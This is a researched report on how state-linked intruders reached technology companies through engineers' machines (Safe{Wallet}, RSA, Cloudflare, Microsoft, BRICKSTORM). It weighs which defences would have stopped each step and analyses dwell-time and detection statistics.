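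On 17 February the hackers changed the JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser, on Safe{Wallet}'s live site. They edited the files directly in the cloud storage that supplied the site, according to Distrust's analysis of findings by Sygnia, another security firm. The change may have affected only one Bybit wallet, as a consultancy cited by heise assumes. Four days later Bybit's staff signed what they took to be a routine transfer. The hackers put clean files back two minutes after the theft, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. Some researchers estimated that Bybit had recovered more than $100 million, which left most of the money missing.

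The technical evidence largely explains the theft without a recruited insider. Investigators found the malicious program and traced the tokens, and Developer1 appears to have been an unwitting employee. The Bybit theft is therefore some of the best evidence that a state group can get from one workstation to a firm's production code. The hackers did not need to break into Bybit itself.

The hackers got in because a developer ran a stranger's program. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation, which promotes the platform but doesn't run it, called the attack unprecedented in scale and sophistication. That is fair about the scale, but the skill was mainly in the later steps, when the hackers worked out how to alter the page without alarming anyone.

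It is less clear how well Safe{Wallet} protected its live site from its own developers. Khan (2025), in *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}*, examined the company's public code five days after the theft and found that it uploaded test and live versions to storage in the same way. In his view, an intruder with the right developer's token could have captured the secrets involved. Nobody has shown that the hackers used this route, but the weakness suggests that testing and production were poorly separated.

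### Job interviews as bait

TraderTraitor, also known as Jade Sleet, appeared at an Indian IT services provider in 2026. The Hacker News' *Jade Sleet Linked to Indian IT Provider Breach* (2026) reports that the security company SentinelOne found two of the group's backdoors on the MacBook of a DevOps engineer, someone who runs the systems that build and deploy software.

In this campaign the hackers pose as an employer, invite an engineer to interview, and direct them to a coding exercise on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The exercise looks like infrastructure work for the supposed employer and uses Terraform, a common tool that sets up cloud systems from written instructions. The engineer first has to run "terraform init", which downloads the extra components the project needs. A file in the hackers' project makes Terraform download these from a domain with a name much like that of Terraform's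 maker, and the components install the backdoors.

The trick suits its targets well because candidates expect to run unfamiliar code in a technical interview and might not get the job if they refuse. They are also unlikely to ask their current employer's security team for advice.

One of the backdoors, FLATROOF, copies browser data, the history of typed commands and the file where a Mac stores its user's passwords. The other, ROOFDECK, lets the hackers run commands on the machine and move from it to others. SC Media's *North Korean hackers target IT firm with macOS backdoors* dates the detection to March 2026 and reports that the hackers installed an updated ROOFDECK later that month, which suggests that they still had access.

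SC Media reports no theft from the provider, so the case is better evidence of how the group reaches engineers than of what it can steal through them. SentinelOne said the victim had no ties to cryptocurrency. The hackers may have been trying to reach the victim's clients, since GitHub had warned in 2023 that the group also targets suppliers of cryptocurrency firms. Their tools had certainly been used for more than reconnaissance, because both backdoors and one of the fake interview projects had featured in an attack on the cryptocurrency platform KelpDAO that spring.

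Other North Korean groups use fake video meetings in much the same way. Google Cloud describes how the group UNC1069 contacted a victim through an executive's hijacked Telegram account, then invited them to a fake Zoom call. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, reports that the group BlueNoroff played its targets genuine recordings of earlier victims so that the other people on the call looked real. Many of those targets were executives, so a company that protects only its engineers would miss them.

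### Home computers, personal accounts and work laptops

Employers have much more control over some of the machines involved in these break-ins than others. An employer usually can't see what runs on a home computer or make sure that anyone updates it, but it can do both on a managed work laptop. Personal accounts on a work device fall in between, because the company controls the machine but doesn't watch the service through which the employee receives messages and files.

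| Break-in | Computer | Way onto it | Way past multi-factor authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastPass, first theft | Company-issued laptop | Unknown | Followed the developer's own login |
| LastPass, second theft | Engineer's home desktop | Flaw in Plex | Captured password and copied cookie |
| Safe{Wallet} | Developer's laptop | Malicious project, perhaps sent to a personal account | Copied session tokens |
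| Indian IT provider | Engineer's MacBook, owner unclear | Probably a fake interview exercise | Unknown |

Only the second LastPass theft clearly involved a home computer. TechRadar calls that machine a laptop, but the ICO identifies it as the engineer's own desktop. Safe{Wallet} probably belongs in the middle group, though this depends on Elastic's inference from the attackers' past habits that the project arrived through Telegram or Discord. Aurora, which reportedly began with an instant message to a Google employee, belongs there too, as does the fake job interview if the Indian engineer was using a work MacBook. The Affirmed Networks engineer's laptop doesn't fit neatly into any of the three groups, because Microsoft says Storm-0558 compromised it before Microsoft owned the company.

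The sample is tiny, and the cases were chosen because the engineers' machines mattered. Still, it is some evidence that a company can't solve the problem by keeping work off home computers.

### Which defence would have broken which step

A rule that only managed devices may open sensitive accounts would have done the most to prevent the second LastPass theft. The engineer could not have opened his work vault on the computer with the keylogger, and the intruder could not have used a stolen password and cookie to open it from another device. The ICO concluded that such a rule would have greatly reduced the risk but not eliminated it, and noted that the first theft began on a company laptop. LastPass has since banned linked accounts and work on personal devices, but it did not finish giving all its staff company phones and computers until the end of 2024.

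Separate passwords for the two accounts would have helped less, because the intruder would only have had to stay undetected until the engineer typed the other one.

A company that manages a laptop can also limit which programs it runs. A strict limit might have stopped the fake stock simulator at Safe{Wallet}, though it would also hinder developers, who try out new code all the time. It would have done little against the interview exercise, because Terraform is the kind of program a company approves for a DevOps engineer. Blocking unfamiliar domains would have been more useful in that case, because Terraform had to fetch the malicious components from one.

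Hardware-bound credentials come in two forms, which stop different attacks. One form, the physical security key, makes a stolen password useless at login. LastPass now requires these keys, and one would have kept the intruder out of the engineer's vault unless the vault accepted the trusted-device cookie instead. A key would not have stopped the tailgating in the first theft, because the developer would have touched it himself. Nor would it have protected Safe{Wallet}, where the hackers stole tokens that Developer1 had already obtained by logging in.

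The other form ties the token itself to a secret in the laptop's hardware, so a copy fails on any other machine. This would have made the attack on Safe{Wallet} harder. heise mentions signs of a commercial VPN and of Kali Linux, an operating system for penetration testing, which suggests that the hackers used the tokens on their own computers. With tokens tied to the hardware, they could still have sent commands through Developer1's Mac, but they would have had to do everything there while he was using it, with a greater chance of being noticed.

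Requiring a second person's approval, by contrast, assumes that an intruder already controls one engineer's machine. Distrust argues for systems like this, which no single compromised person can defeat. At LastPass, each of the four engineers held the complete unlocking key, so the intruder needed to compromise only one of them. If LastPass had split the key so that two engineers had to combine their parts, the intruder would also have needed a second engineer's vault.

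At Safe{Wallet}, two-person approval would have had to cover the storage behind the live site. Many companies already require a colleague to review new code before it enters the repository, but the hackers bypassed any such review by editing the finished files, as the SolarWinds intruders had by tampering with the build system. A rule that the storage accept only files from releases approved by two people would have stopped the hackers on 17 February, unless Developer1 could switch the rule off.

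Bybit lost the money even though it required several people to approve the transaction. They all relied on a page that the hackers controlled, so the extra approvals added no independent check. To catch the switch, at least one of them would have had to read the transaction on a device that didn't depend on Safe{Wallet}'s site.

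## Whether separated production systems held

Requiring a second person's approval limits what an intruder can do from one engineer's computer. Companies also try to keep their most sensitive systems separate from the machines staff use for email and documents. At Marlow, this separation kept the intruder who had Dana's laptop and token from entering production.

### Four ways to separate systems

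Network segmentation divides a company's network into zones and allows only approved connections between them. Marlow's firewall might let office computers reach the production gateway but nothing else in production. Every approved connection is also a possible route for an intruder, and companies tend to add more over the years for backups, updates and repairs.

A company can also give its engineers separate accounts and devices for production work. Dana would read email on one laptop and manage the payroll service from another, which has a different account and no access to email or the web. An intruder who compromised the first laptop with a phishing document would find no production token there. This fails if Dana keeps the production password in her email or if her everyday account can reset it.

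A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without releasing it. Marlow's login service would send each new token to the HSM, which would sign it and return the signature. An intruder who took over the login service could still request signatures, much as the SolarWinds intruders got their code signed without stealing the signing key. But the requests would stop once Marlow removed the intruder, whereas a stolen key works until someone cancels it.

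A disconnected machine has no network connection, so staff have to carry data to and from it. A remote intruder can reach it only indirectly, for example through an infected memory stick. A service that answers customers all day can't run this way, so disconnection suits things a company seldom needs, such as backup copies and master keys. Disconnection also doesn't protect against misled users. Bybit kept its wallet's keys offline, but its staff were tricked into signing the thieves' transfer.

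### RSA: the secrets behind SecurID

In March 2011 intruders stole data about SecurID, the main product of the security company RSA. To log in, SecurID users enter a changing code shown on a key fob. The fob and the login server share a secret called a seed. Anyone with the seed can calculate the code without the fob, although a thief would also need to know whose fob the seed belongs to.

Much of the detail comes from two former RSA executives who spoke a decade later on Malicious Life's *RSA Breach*, a two-part podcast made with the security company Cybereason. Sam Curry had been RSA's chief technology officer and by then worked for Cybereason, and Dave Castignola had been an RSA vice-president. Their memories don't always fit the podcast's timeline. For example, Castignola recalls a phone call about the incident on a Monday morning, but according to the podcast, an employee noticed the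 theft that evening.

According to Curry, the intruders first hacked a company that handled recruitment for RSA and had much weaker security. Someone then opened an emailed Excel spreadsheet about recruiting, which showed no warning and installed a customised version of Poison Ivy, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Curry says the email came from the recruitment company, but the podcast's host says it only appeared to, so it is unclear whether the intruders used the company's account or imitated it.

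The intruders gained more powerful permissions and moved through RSA's network until they reached the SecurID seeds. Neither man describes these steps, or how RSA had meant to isolate where it stored them. But the seeds left RSA over the network, so the intruders must have found a connected route to the store or to a copy of it. RSA also had a tool meant to stop encrypted data from leaving, but Castignola says the intruders had corrupted it.

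On 14 March an employee noticed suspicious outgoing data and shut down production, according to Malicious Life. This stopped the transfer after about half the SecurID data had been taken. RSA announced the breach three days later.

RSA's analysts had meanwhile left the intruders in place for a time to study them. Curry describes about eight people who kept regular hours and lunch breaks, almost exactly 12 hours out of step with RSA's offices in Massachusetts. The analysts were fairly sure this group was in China. As they prepared to expel it, they found a second, more skilled group from the same country, which had hacked the first. RSA also began to trace employees' movements because it feared someone had blackmailed or compromised insiders. Neither Curry nor Castignola says it found any such insiders.

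The two men claim that the theft may have done no harm, and Curry calls the breach "probably a non-event". The stolen secrets were inside an encrypted file, and RSA didn't know whether the intruders had the key. Five weeks after the first attack, intruders tried again and failed. RSA first assumed that they wanted the other half of the data. By October, Curry says, RSA had found evidence that they wanted the key, which meant that they had never had it.

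That is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. In June 2011 RSA said that intruders had used information from the March theft to attack the defence company Lockheed Martin, which said it had stopped them. The Cyber Safety Review Board says without qualification that the intruders stole the secret keys behind SecurID's codes. RSA's statement didn't specify which information the attackers had used, so it doesn't prove they had working seeds. But RSA made the statement at the time and against its own interest. Curry doesn't describe the evidence from October, and RSA chose not to publish its conclusion, so outsiders couldn't test it.

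In either case, the separation around the seeds failed in March. If Curry is right, RSA was saved by keeping the decryption key somewhere the intruders didn't reach. He says the April attack failed because "we were still shut down", not because security had improved. RSA had taken its systems offline to rebuild them, which a company can do for a few weeks in an emergency but not during normal business.

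### Cloudflare: four forgotten credentials

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that carries and protects other companies' internet traffic. In November 2023 an intruder got into its internal documents and source code, then tried to go further and failed. The company's account is unusually detailed.

It began with a breach at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses. On 20 October 2023 Cloudflare said that an intruder had used a token stolen in that breach to get into its Okta system, and that it had contained the intrusion, as TechTarget later recalled. Cloudflare then had to replace thousands of credentials that the breach had exposed. According to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, it missed four because it wrongly believed that nobody was using them:

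- a token that gave remote access to its Atlassian system, which holds the company's internal wiki, bug reports and source code;
- an account with administrator rights over the bug reports;
- an account that could open the source code;
- an account for a separate cloud environment that ran Cloudflare's app marketplace.

The intruder began trying the stolen credentials on 14 November and failed to get into Cloudflare's Okta system or customer dashboard. The intruder did get into the marketplace environment, but Cloudflare had segmented it from its global network and customer data, so the intruder could not reach either from there.

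The Atlassian system was much more useful to the intruder. From 15 November the intruder searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token". They opened 202 of the wiki's 194,100 pages and 36 of about two million bug reports, on subjects such as replacing secrets, bypassing multi-factor authentication and Cloudflare's own response to the Okta breach. The intruder also created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's and would have kept working even if Cloudflare had cancelled the stolen accounts.

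On 22 November the intruder installed Sliver, a remote-control tool that both red teams and criminals use, on the Atlassian server. Over the next day the intruder viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and packed 76 into archives on that server. Cloudflare couldn't confirm that the intruder had taken the archives, but assumed so. Nearly all 76 repositories concerned backups, remote access, logins and the running of the global network. Cloudflare said it didn't consider its source code especially valuable, since it sells a service and had already published much of the code. It worried more about secrets in the repositories, and found a small number, all encrypted.

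From the Atlassian server, the intruder also tried to enter a console server, a machine for managing other equipment, in a São Paulo data centre that Cloudflare had not yet put into service. The attempt was possible because Cloudflare had failed to enforce a rule limiting which machines could connect to the console server, a kind of gap that can easily occur while staff are still setting up a site. The intruder still could not get in. Cloudflare doesn't say exactly what stopped the intruder there, but it credits its access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys in general. It later returned the São Paulo equipment to the manufacturers, who found no tampering, and replaced it anyway.

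The intruder set off an automatic alert on 23 November by adding one of the stolen accounts to an administrator group. Cloudflare's staff disabled the account within 40 minutes, and the last activity they saw was the next morning.

Cloudflare brought in CrowdStrike on 26 November for an independent assessment. CrowdStrike found no activity that Cloudflare had missed and agreed on when the intrusion had ended. This makes the account considerably more credible than Cloudflare's word alone, although the public has only Cloudflare's report of CrowdStrike's conclusions. Cloudflare also acted as though it might have missed something, replacing more than 5,000 production credentials, examining 4,893 systems and rebuilding every machine in its global network.

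The attribution to a state is much less certain. Prince and colleagues "believe" a nation-state attacker was responsible, and in their conclusion they say "likely". They base this on work with people in industry and government, but they name no country or group and publish no supporting evidence. The patient search for ways into the global network fits a state, but the tools aren't evidence of one, because anyone could have used leaked credentials and Sliver. Cloudflare therefore belongs among the state cases only provisionally. Whether its barriers worked depends less on who the intruder was, though a state could have brought more resources to a second attempt.

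### Held, not attacked, or no evidence of access

Cloudflare's logs recorded attempts on its build system, release system, network configuration and some other internal systems. The barriers around these held, and every attempt failed. Prince and colleagues say only that they saw no evidence of access to other assets, including encryption keys, customer databases and AI models. They don't say that the intruder tried to reach these, so their account doesn't show how strong the barriers around them were.

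The reliability of a finding of "no evidence of access" also depends on the records behind it. The board reports that Microsoft found no evidence of a breach in the perimeter of its signing system, yet Storm-0558 had a key from that system. The table applies these distinctions to the main cases.

| Case | Barrier | Did it hold? | Who says so | How well checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Access to the code repository | No; developers' computers already had access | One unnamed person | No public review |
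| RSA, 2011 | Protection of the SecurID secrets | No in March; the shutdown held in April | RSA for the theft; Curry for April | No public review; accounts conflict |
| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | Access to the build system | No | SolarWinds, CrowdStrike | Well; outside firms studied the malicious code |
| Microsoft, 2020 | Between staff accounts and live services | No evidence of access | Microsoft | Internal investigation |
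| Microsoft signing key, by 2023 | Isolation of the signing system | The key got out; nobody knows how | Cyber Safety Review Board | Well for the result, not for the cause |
| LastPass, 2022 | Between staff computers and the live service | No reported access; the intruder took the backups | LastPass | A regulator investigated the thefts |
| Microsoft, 2023–2024 | Between corporate email and customer-facing systems | No evidence of compromise | Microsoft | Microsoft had to revise its assurance about source code |
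| Cloudflare, 2023 | Between the Atlassian server and the global network | Yes, against recorded attempts | Cloudflare | CrowdStrike reviewed it |
| Safe{Wallet}, 2025 | Between a developer's laptop and the live site | No | Safe{Wallet} | Well; an outside firm traced the changes |
| F5, 2025 | Protection of the build and release systems | No evidence of tampering | F5 | Two research firms supported the finding |
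| ConnectWise, 2026 | Protection of the backup service's credential | No; nobody has explained the theft | ConnectWise, Microsoft | The later sign-ins well; the theft itself not |

Cloudflare is the only case here in which a company recorded an intruder's failed attempts to get from its internal systems into its most sensitive ones and an outside firm reviewed the evidence. Microsoft's 2020 claim comes fairly close, because the company said the intruder could not get privileged credentials, which is stronger than saying it saw no sign that the intruder had got them. But the claim doesn't describe the attempts or mention an outside review.

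Where separation failed, the intruders often used a connection that the company needed. SolarWinds' build system had to accept code from developers, and Safe{Wallet}'s developers had to publish to the live site. LastPass had to store its backups somewhere other than its own data centres. ConnectWise's backup application had to log in to customers' tenants. If Microsoft's leading hypothesis about its signing key is right, the key left the production system because engineers needed material from it to investigate faults. A company can't simply remove such connections, so its security depends on how tightly it restricts what passes through them.

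The table can't show how often separation works. A company whose production gateway blocks an intruder has little to announce, and Cloudflare was unusual in publishing so much about an attack that it says did not harm its customers. Most of the other cases became public because the intruders had taken something or because customers needed a warning. Separation therefore probably holds more often than these cases suggest, but how much more often is unknown.

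### How other cloud providers protected their keys

Microsoft had separated its production environment from its corporate network before Storm-0558 got the signing key, but the board concluded that the company had still "insufficiently protected" the keys of its consumer login system. The board recommended that cloud providers keep keys in isolated systems, using hardware security modules (HSMs) where they can. It accepted that traditional HSMs may not be workable for some very large services, but said those providers should still store keys apart from everything else and release them as little as possible.

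Several of Microsoft's competitors had also limited what a thief could do with a stolen key or token. The board gives these examples:

- Amazon Web Services gives each customer separate keys for each of its users or roles. The customer's software derives narrower signing keys from them and signs every request, and each signature authorises only that one action. No token exists for an intruder to copy and reuse.
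- Oracle requires each customer to have its own pair of keys, which signs every request that the customer sends.
- Google, besides recording tokens in a database as it issues them, shortened the period for which it accepts tokens that have no such record.

If Microsoft had used a separate key for each customer, the key that Storm-0558 stole would have opened only one customer's mail. Per-customer keys complement the separation of production systems because they reduce the loss when a barrier fails. However, the company would have many more keys to manage, so it would need to automate that work.

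Some providers also add private data to their tokens to make forgeries easier to spot. The board said this could help as an early warning, but that an intruder might notice the data and copy it.

The board learned about these practices mainly from the providers, some of which compete with Microsoft. It says that each practice it recommended was used by at least one major provider, so the practices are feasible. But the board investigated an intrusion at Microsoft and did not test the other companies' defences, so its findings don't show that the practices would stop a determined state. It recommended that CISA check every year which practices the major providers follow and publish the results.

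### What Microsoft says it has changed

Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative covers all the forms of separation described above except full disconnection. It started with the signing keys. According to TechTarget, Microsoft wrote in its first progress report that it now generated, stored and automatically replaced the keys of both its login systems in an HSM service. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) reported that Microsoft moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines in April 2025. These keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs, so someone who controls the underlying computer can't simply read it. Microsoft says it had moved about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for organisations by November 2025.

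A hardware security module (HSM) would prevent the leak that Microsoft described in 2023 if the key never left the device, since a crashing program can't write out a key it doesn't hold. Microsoft still has to control who can ask the HSM for signatures.

Microsoft said in its November 2025 update that all access to production now required locked-down devices. This helps prevent a repeat of 2021, when Storm-0558 used an engineer's compromised laptop to enter the corporate network. Microsoft also said it kept security logs from its production infrastructure for two years, which is less than the board had recommended for signing keys.

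The latest report, from July 2026, gives these figures alongside the earlier ones.

| Measure | Earlier | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of credentials that could cross from one environment to another | About 94% in April 2025; about 98% in November 2025 | 98.7% |
| Logins with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication | 99.6% of users and devices in November 2025 | 99.97% of user and device pairs |
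| Unused applications removed | 83,000 more in the November 2025 update | 1.4 million |
| Resources with public access removed | "Thousands" in November 2025 | More than 732,000 |

Midnight Blizzard used a forgotten test application to get from a test tenant into corporate email. Microsoft has built an AI system that looks for chains of small weaknesses across a service's code, logins and network, and says its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings. Such a tool might have flagged the old application, which was dangerous because it combined a weak login with broad permissions.

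The programme isn't finished. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed 28 objectives, five of them close to completion. In Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. If there are still 28, the other ten are further behind.

All these figures come from Microsoft, and they measure how much of the work it has done rather than how well the barriers would resist an intruder. The remaining 1.3% of cross-environment credentials could be harmless, or could include one that gives access to production systems.

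## How long intruders stayed and who found them

Barriers inside a company give its staff time to notice an intruder, even one who eventually gets through. This time is usually measured as dwell time. Most of the large cases have more than one defensible dwell time, because investigators can choose different events as its start and end.

### One intrusion, several dwell times

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
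|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft signing key | First known theft of email, 15 May 2023 | State Department's report, 16 June 2023 | 32 days |
| Microsoft signing key | Earlier break-in, April 2021 | The same report | About 26 months |
| SolarWinds | Probable creation of SUNSPOT, 20 February 2020 | FireEye's warning, 12 December 2020 | 296 days |
| SolarWinds | First access, about January 2019 | The same warning | About 23 months |
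| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft | Guessed password, late November 2023 | Detection, 12 January 2024 | About 7 weeks |
| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft | The same password | Microsoft's report of continuing attempts, 8 March 2024 | About 15 weeks |
| HPE | Email theft begins, May 2023 | An outsider's warning, 12 December 2023 | About 7 months |
| Cloudflare | First use of stolen credentials, 14 November 2023 | Automatic alert, 23 November 2023 | 9 days |
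| Safe{Wallet} | Developer's laptop, 4 February 2025 | Theft from Bybit, 21 February 2025 | 17 days |

In the signing-key case, the 32 days cover only the reading of email. The 26-month figure assumes that Storm-0558 got the key through the 2021 break-in, as Microsoft suspects. It doesn't describe a continuous stay, since Microsoft places the group in its corporate network only from April to August 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board writes that Microsoft re-examined that break-in during its 2023 investigation, which suggests that the company already knew about it. If Microsoft's suspicion is right, the company failed to notice the loss of the key for two years.

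Both SolarWinds figures are sound. The shorter one covers the tampering with Orion, and the longer one covers the intruders' whole time inside the company. The end date of the Midnight Blizzard intrusion is uncertain because the group kept using stolen passwords after Microsoft had closed the mailboxes.

Better records can also change the estimated dwell time. Microsoft told the US Commerce Department on 23 June 2023 that Storm-0558 had entered the department's email on 21 June. Logs later showed access on 6 June, which raised the estimate from two days to 17.

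### Mandiant's medians since 2011

Mandiant publishes a median dwell time each year for the intrusions it investigates. This measure ends at detection, so it excludes the time needed to remove the attacker. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) gives the figures for 2011 to 2024, and its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) adds those for 2025.

| Year of investigation | Median dwell time in days | Victims who learned from outsiders |
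|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 94% |
| 2012 | 243 | 63% |
| 2013 | 229 | 67% |
| 2014 | 205 | 69% |
| 2015 | 146 | 53% |
| 2016 | 99 | 47% |
| 2017 | 101 | 38% |
| 2018 | 78 | 41% |
| 2019 | 56 | 53% |
| 2020 | 24 | 41% |
| 2021 | 21 | 47% |
| 2022 | 16 | 63% |
| 2023 | 10 | 54% |
| 2024 | 11 | 57% |
| 2025 | 14 | 48% |

The last column includes victims who learned of the intrusion from the attacker, usually through a ransom note. Without them, the share is 43% for 2024 and 34% for 2025.

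Ransomware accounts for part of the fall in the median length of stay. A gang that encrypts a company's files has to announce itself to be paid, and it gains by doing so quickly. In 2024, when ransomware made up 21% of Mandiant's investigations, the median was five days for victims who learned of the intrusion from the attacker, ten for those who found it themselves, and 26 for those who heard from someone else, such as the police or a security company.

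The mix of cases can greatly change the median length of stay. Suppose an investigator handles nine intrusions in a year, five by spies who stay 120 days and four by gangs that announce themselves after five days. The median, or middle value, is 120 days. If the next year's cases are four by spies and five by gangs, the median drops to five days, even though the spies still stay 120 days.

The overall median is a poor guide to espionage, because spies have no reason to reveal themselves with a ransom note. The median stay for espionage in 2025 was 122 days, nearly nine times the overall median of 14. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers hired under false names, whose cases also had a median of 122 days. Those workers are insiders, so remote intruders are not the only ones who stay for a long time. Google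 Cloud reports that insiders accounted for 6% of the 2025 intrusions with a known starting point. Most were North Korean workers, but some were employees or contractors whom criminals had bribed for their credentials.

Detection has probably improved as well. Among intrusions that victims found themselves, the median stay fell from 56 days in 2015 to 10 in 2024. But that group includes ransomware attacks, which a company may notice before it reads the ransom note, so the improvement against spies could be much smaller. Even in 2024, 7.5% of the intrusions had lasted more than a year.

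The date an intrusion began is often uncertain too. Mandiant couldn't determine how the intruder got in for 34% of its 2024 cases, and said this pointed to gaps in companies' logs and detection. When the earliest records are missing, the measured dwell time may be shorter than the actual one.

### BRICKSTORM: more than a year on unwatched machines

Some of the longest recent stays involved BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that Mandiant has been finding in American organisations since March 2025. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) attributes the intrusions to UNC5221, a suspected Chinese group, and to closely related groups. CyberScoop reported that the researchers did not yet fully know who was behind the malware or how far the campaign reached. Other researchers have treated UNC5221 as another name for Silk Typhoon, but Google considers them separate.

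The main targets included law firms, providers of online software, companies that handle other firms' office work, and technology companies. Yoder and colleagues suggest that the software and technology firms were valuable for more than ordinary espionage, because their data could help the group develop zero-days and access to them could let it reach their customers.

The group usually installed BRICKSTORM on appliances, which are devices or systems built for one job, such as directing network traffic. Many appliances can't run endpoint detection and response (EDR), the software companies normally use to protect laptops and servers. EDR watches what programs do and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. Security teams also tend not to monitor appliances, and sometimes don't know the company has them.

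Across several victims, the intrusions followed this pattern:

1. The group put BRICKSTORM on an appliance, often at the edge of the network, and probably captured credentials there.
2. It used valid credentials to log in to VMware's vCenter, which administrators use to control an organisation's virtual machines.
3. At one victim, it added code to vCenter's login page that could copy administrators' passwords.
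4. In at least two cases, it cloned virtual machines that handled logins or stored secrets. It never switched the clones on, so the security software on them never ran, but it could still copy their files.
5. It read selected mailboxes, in some cases those of developers and system administrators, and at several victims it downloaded source-code repositories as ZIP files.

The group read the mail using applications with permission to open any mailbox, in some cases through the same role that Midnight Blizzard had used at Microsoft.

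The intruders remained undetected for a mean of 393 days, slightly longer than the average of 356 days that Mandiant reported for APT1 in 2013. A few very long stays can raise a mean, so the 393-day figure isn't directly comparable with Mandiant's medians.

Stays of this length often outlasted the victims' logs. Google Cloud describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs. A company that discovered the group after 393 days and had kept 90 days of logs would have lost the records of the first 303 days, including those that showed how the group got in. Investigators established that the group had used a zero-day in at least one case. In other cases, they found signs of early activity on edge appliances but no definite proof of how the group had taken them over. The group had also run scripts to hide how it got in.

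Hutchins and his co-authors had argued that reuse gives defenders a chance to recognise an intruder. Yoder and colleagues saw no server name or copy of the malware reused from one victim to another, so known indicators were little help in finding this group. At one victim, after the investigation had begun, the group installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM, set to stay silent until a date months later. A company that stopped looking once the known backdoors were gone could have missed this copy.

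BRICKSTORM is good evidence that a state-linked group can stay inside technology firms for a long time and copy source code. Mandiant did not name its clients, so outsiders can't judge how closely they guarded that code. Because logs are missing, nobody can rule out inside help at every victim, although the activity on appliances and the captured credentials could plausibly explain the intrusions without it.

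### How the State Department found Storm-0558

The State Department caught Storm-0558 with a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes in Microsoft's Exchange Online. At the time, customers had to pay for a premium licence to see it. According to the board, few if any of the other victims had done so.

The log produces a huge number of entries, and few organisations analysed it in detail. The department's security team had three years' experience investigating unusual access to mailboxes. It listed the applications that read the department's mail, worked out what they normally did, and wrote rules, including one called "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when something departed from the pattern.

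Analysts noticed unusual access on 15 June 2023, and a detection rule called Big Yellow Taxi produced several alerts the next day. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The analysts rated the event only moderately serious, but they pursued it and contacted Microsoft on Friday 16 June. They worked through the holiday weekend and by Monday had established that an intruder had entered six accounts. The targets' link to the secretary of state's trip to Beijing helped them focus their analysis.

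CISA tested the group's method and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in this log. Another customer with the log and a good detection rule could therefore have caught the group. But customers without the premium licence could not investigate properly even afterwards. Microsoft switched on the log for the Commerce Department after the theft but could not supply earlier entries because it had not collected them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the same difficulty when it tried to check Microsoft's account of earlier activity.

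The board recommended that cloud providers give customers such logs free of charge and keep them for at least six months. Six months of logs would have covered an email theft lasting several weeks, but that is less than half the average BRICKSTORM stay, so the logs would often not have gone back far enough to show how that group got in.

### Who noticed first

The table lists the State Department and FireEye as customers, although the State Department was also part of a government and FireEye was also a security company. They saw the intruders' activity because they were customers of Microsoft and SolarWinds, respectively.

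| Discoverer | Case | What revealed the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | Google, 2009 | Not public |
| The victim | RSA, 2011 | An employee noticed suspicious outgoing data |
| The victim | LastPass, 2022 (no state identified) | Automatic alerts from its cloud provider |
| The victim | Cloudflare, 2023 | An alert about a change to an administrator group |
| The victim | Microsoft's corporate email, 2024 | Records of how programs had fetched mail |
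| A customer | SolarWinds, 2020 | FireEye investigated a newly registered phone |
| A customer | Microsoft signing key, 2023 | The State Department's mailbox alerts |
| A customer | Safe{Wallet}, 2025 | Bybit's money left its wallet |
| Another firm | More than 30 other possible targets of Aurora | Google notified them |
| An unnamed outsider | HPE, 2023 | Not public |

F5 and ConnectWise are missing because F5 has said when it learned of its intrusion but not whether someone else told it, and it isn't clear who first noticed the misuse of ConnectWise's credential.

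In the build system and signing key cases, a customer noticed what the company had missed. The intruders had to use those assets against other organisations, which gave those organisations a chance to detect the intrusion. If Storm-0558 had stolen the key and never used it, the State Department would have had nothing to detect. Customers would also have nothing to detect if an intruder copied source code and only studied it in private.

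Governments appear in the table only as customers, but they may warn companies more often than this suggests. Police and intelligence agencies may do so without either side announcing it, and HPE's unnamed source could have been one of them.

### Detection when theft takes hours

Intruders can complete a theft even when their dwell time is short. By Markoff's account, the Aurora intruders took Google's login software in less than two days. In an example log from a BRICKSTORM case, an intruder began cloning a server that controlled logins and deleted the clone 28 minutes later. LastPass's intruder finished copying customer backups on 22 September 2022, more than three weeks before the first alert about that theft.

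Defenders often have their best chance to intervene while an intruder is still searching, because finding an asset usually takes longer than copying it. The hackers at Safe{Wallet} spent 12 days in its cloud account before changing the live site. The intruder at Cloudflare searched the internal wiki for about a week before packing source code into archives. Alerts at this stage often look minor, and security teams may leave them for later. That has become riskier because criminals now pass access to each other much faster. According to Google Cloud, the median time between one group's first access and its handover to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Those figures cover crime rather than espionage, but a defender may not know at first which kind of intruder is responsible.

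A person can also interrupt a slow transfer, as the RSA employee did after about half the SecurID data had gone. When a transfer takes only minutes, a person can't react in time, so the company needs automatic controls, such as a limit on how much data one account can export. False alarms from such controls disrupt legitimate work. If Big Yellow Taxi had blocked access every time it raised an alert, its earlier false alarms would have interrupted legitimate use of officials' mailboxes. Automatic blocking is more practical for systems that rarely need to export large amounts of data.

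A company that discovers an intrusion late can still cancel a stolen key, but it can't take back copied source code or customer data.

### Intrusions nobody found

All these figures leave out undiscovered intrusions, including those still going on, some of which may already be very long. An intrusion that began in 2024 and is discovered in 2028 will enter Mandiant's medians only with the 2028 cases. The series also doesn't cover all victims, because it includes only intrusions that Mandiant investigated.

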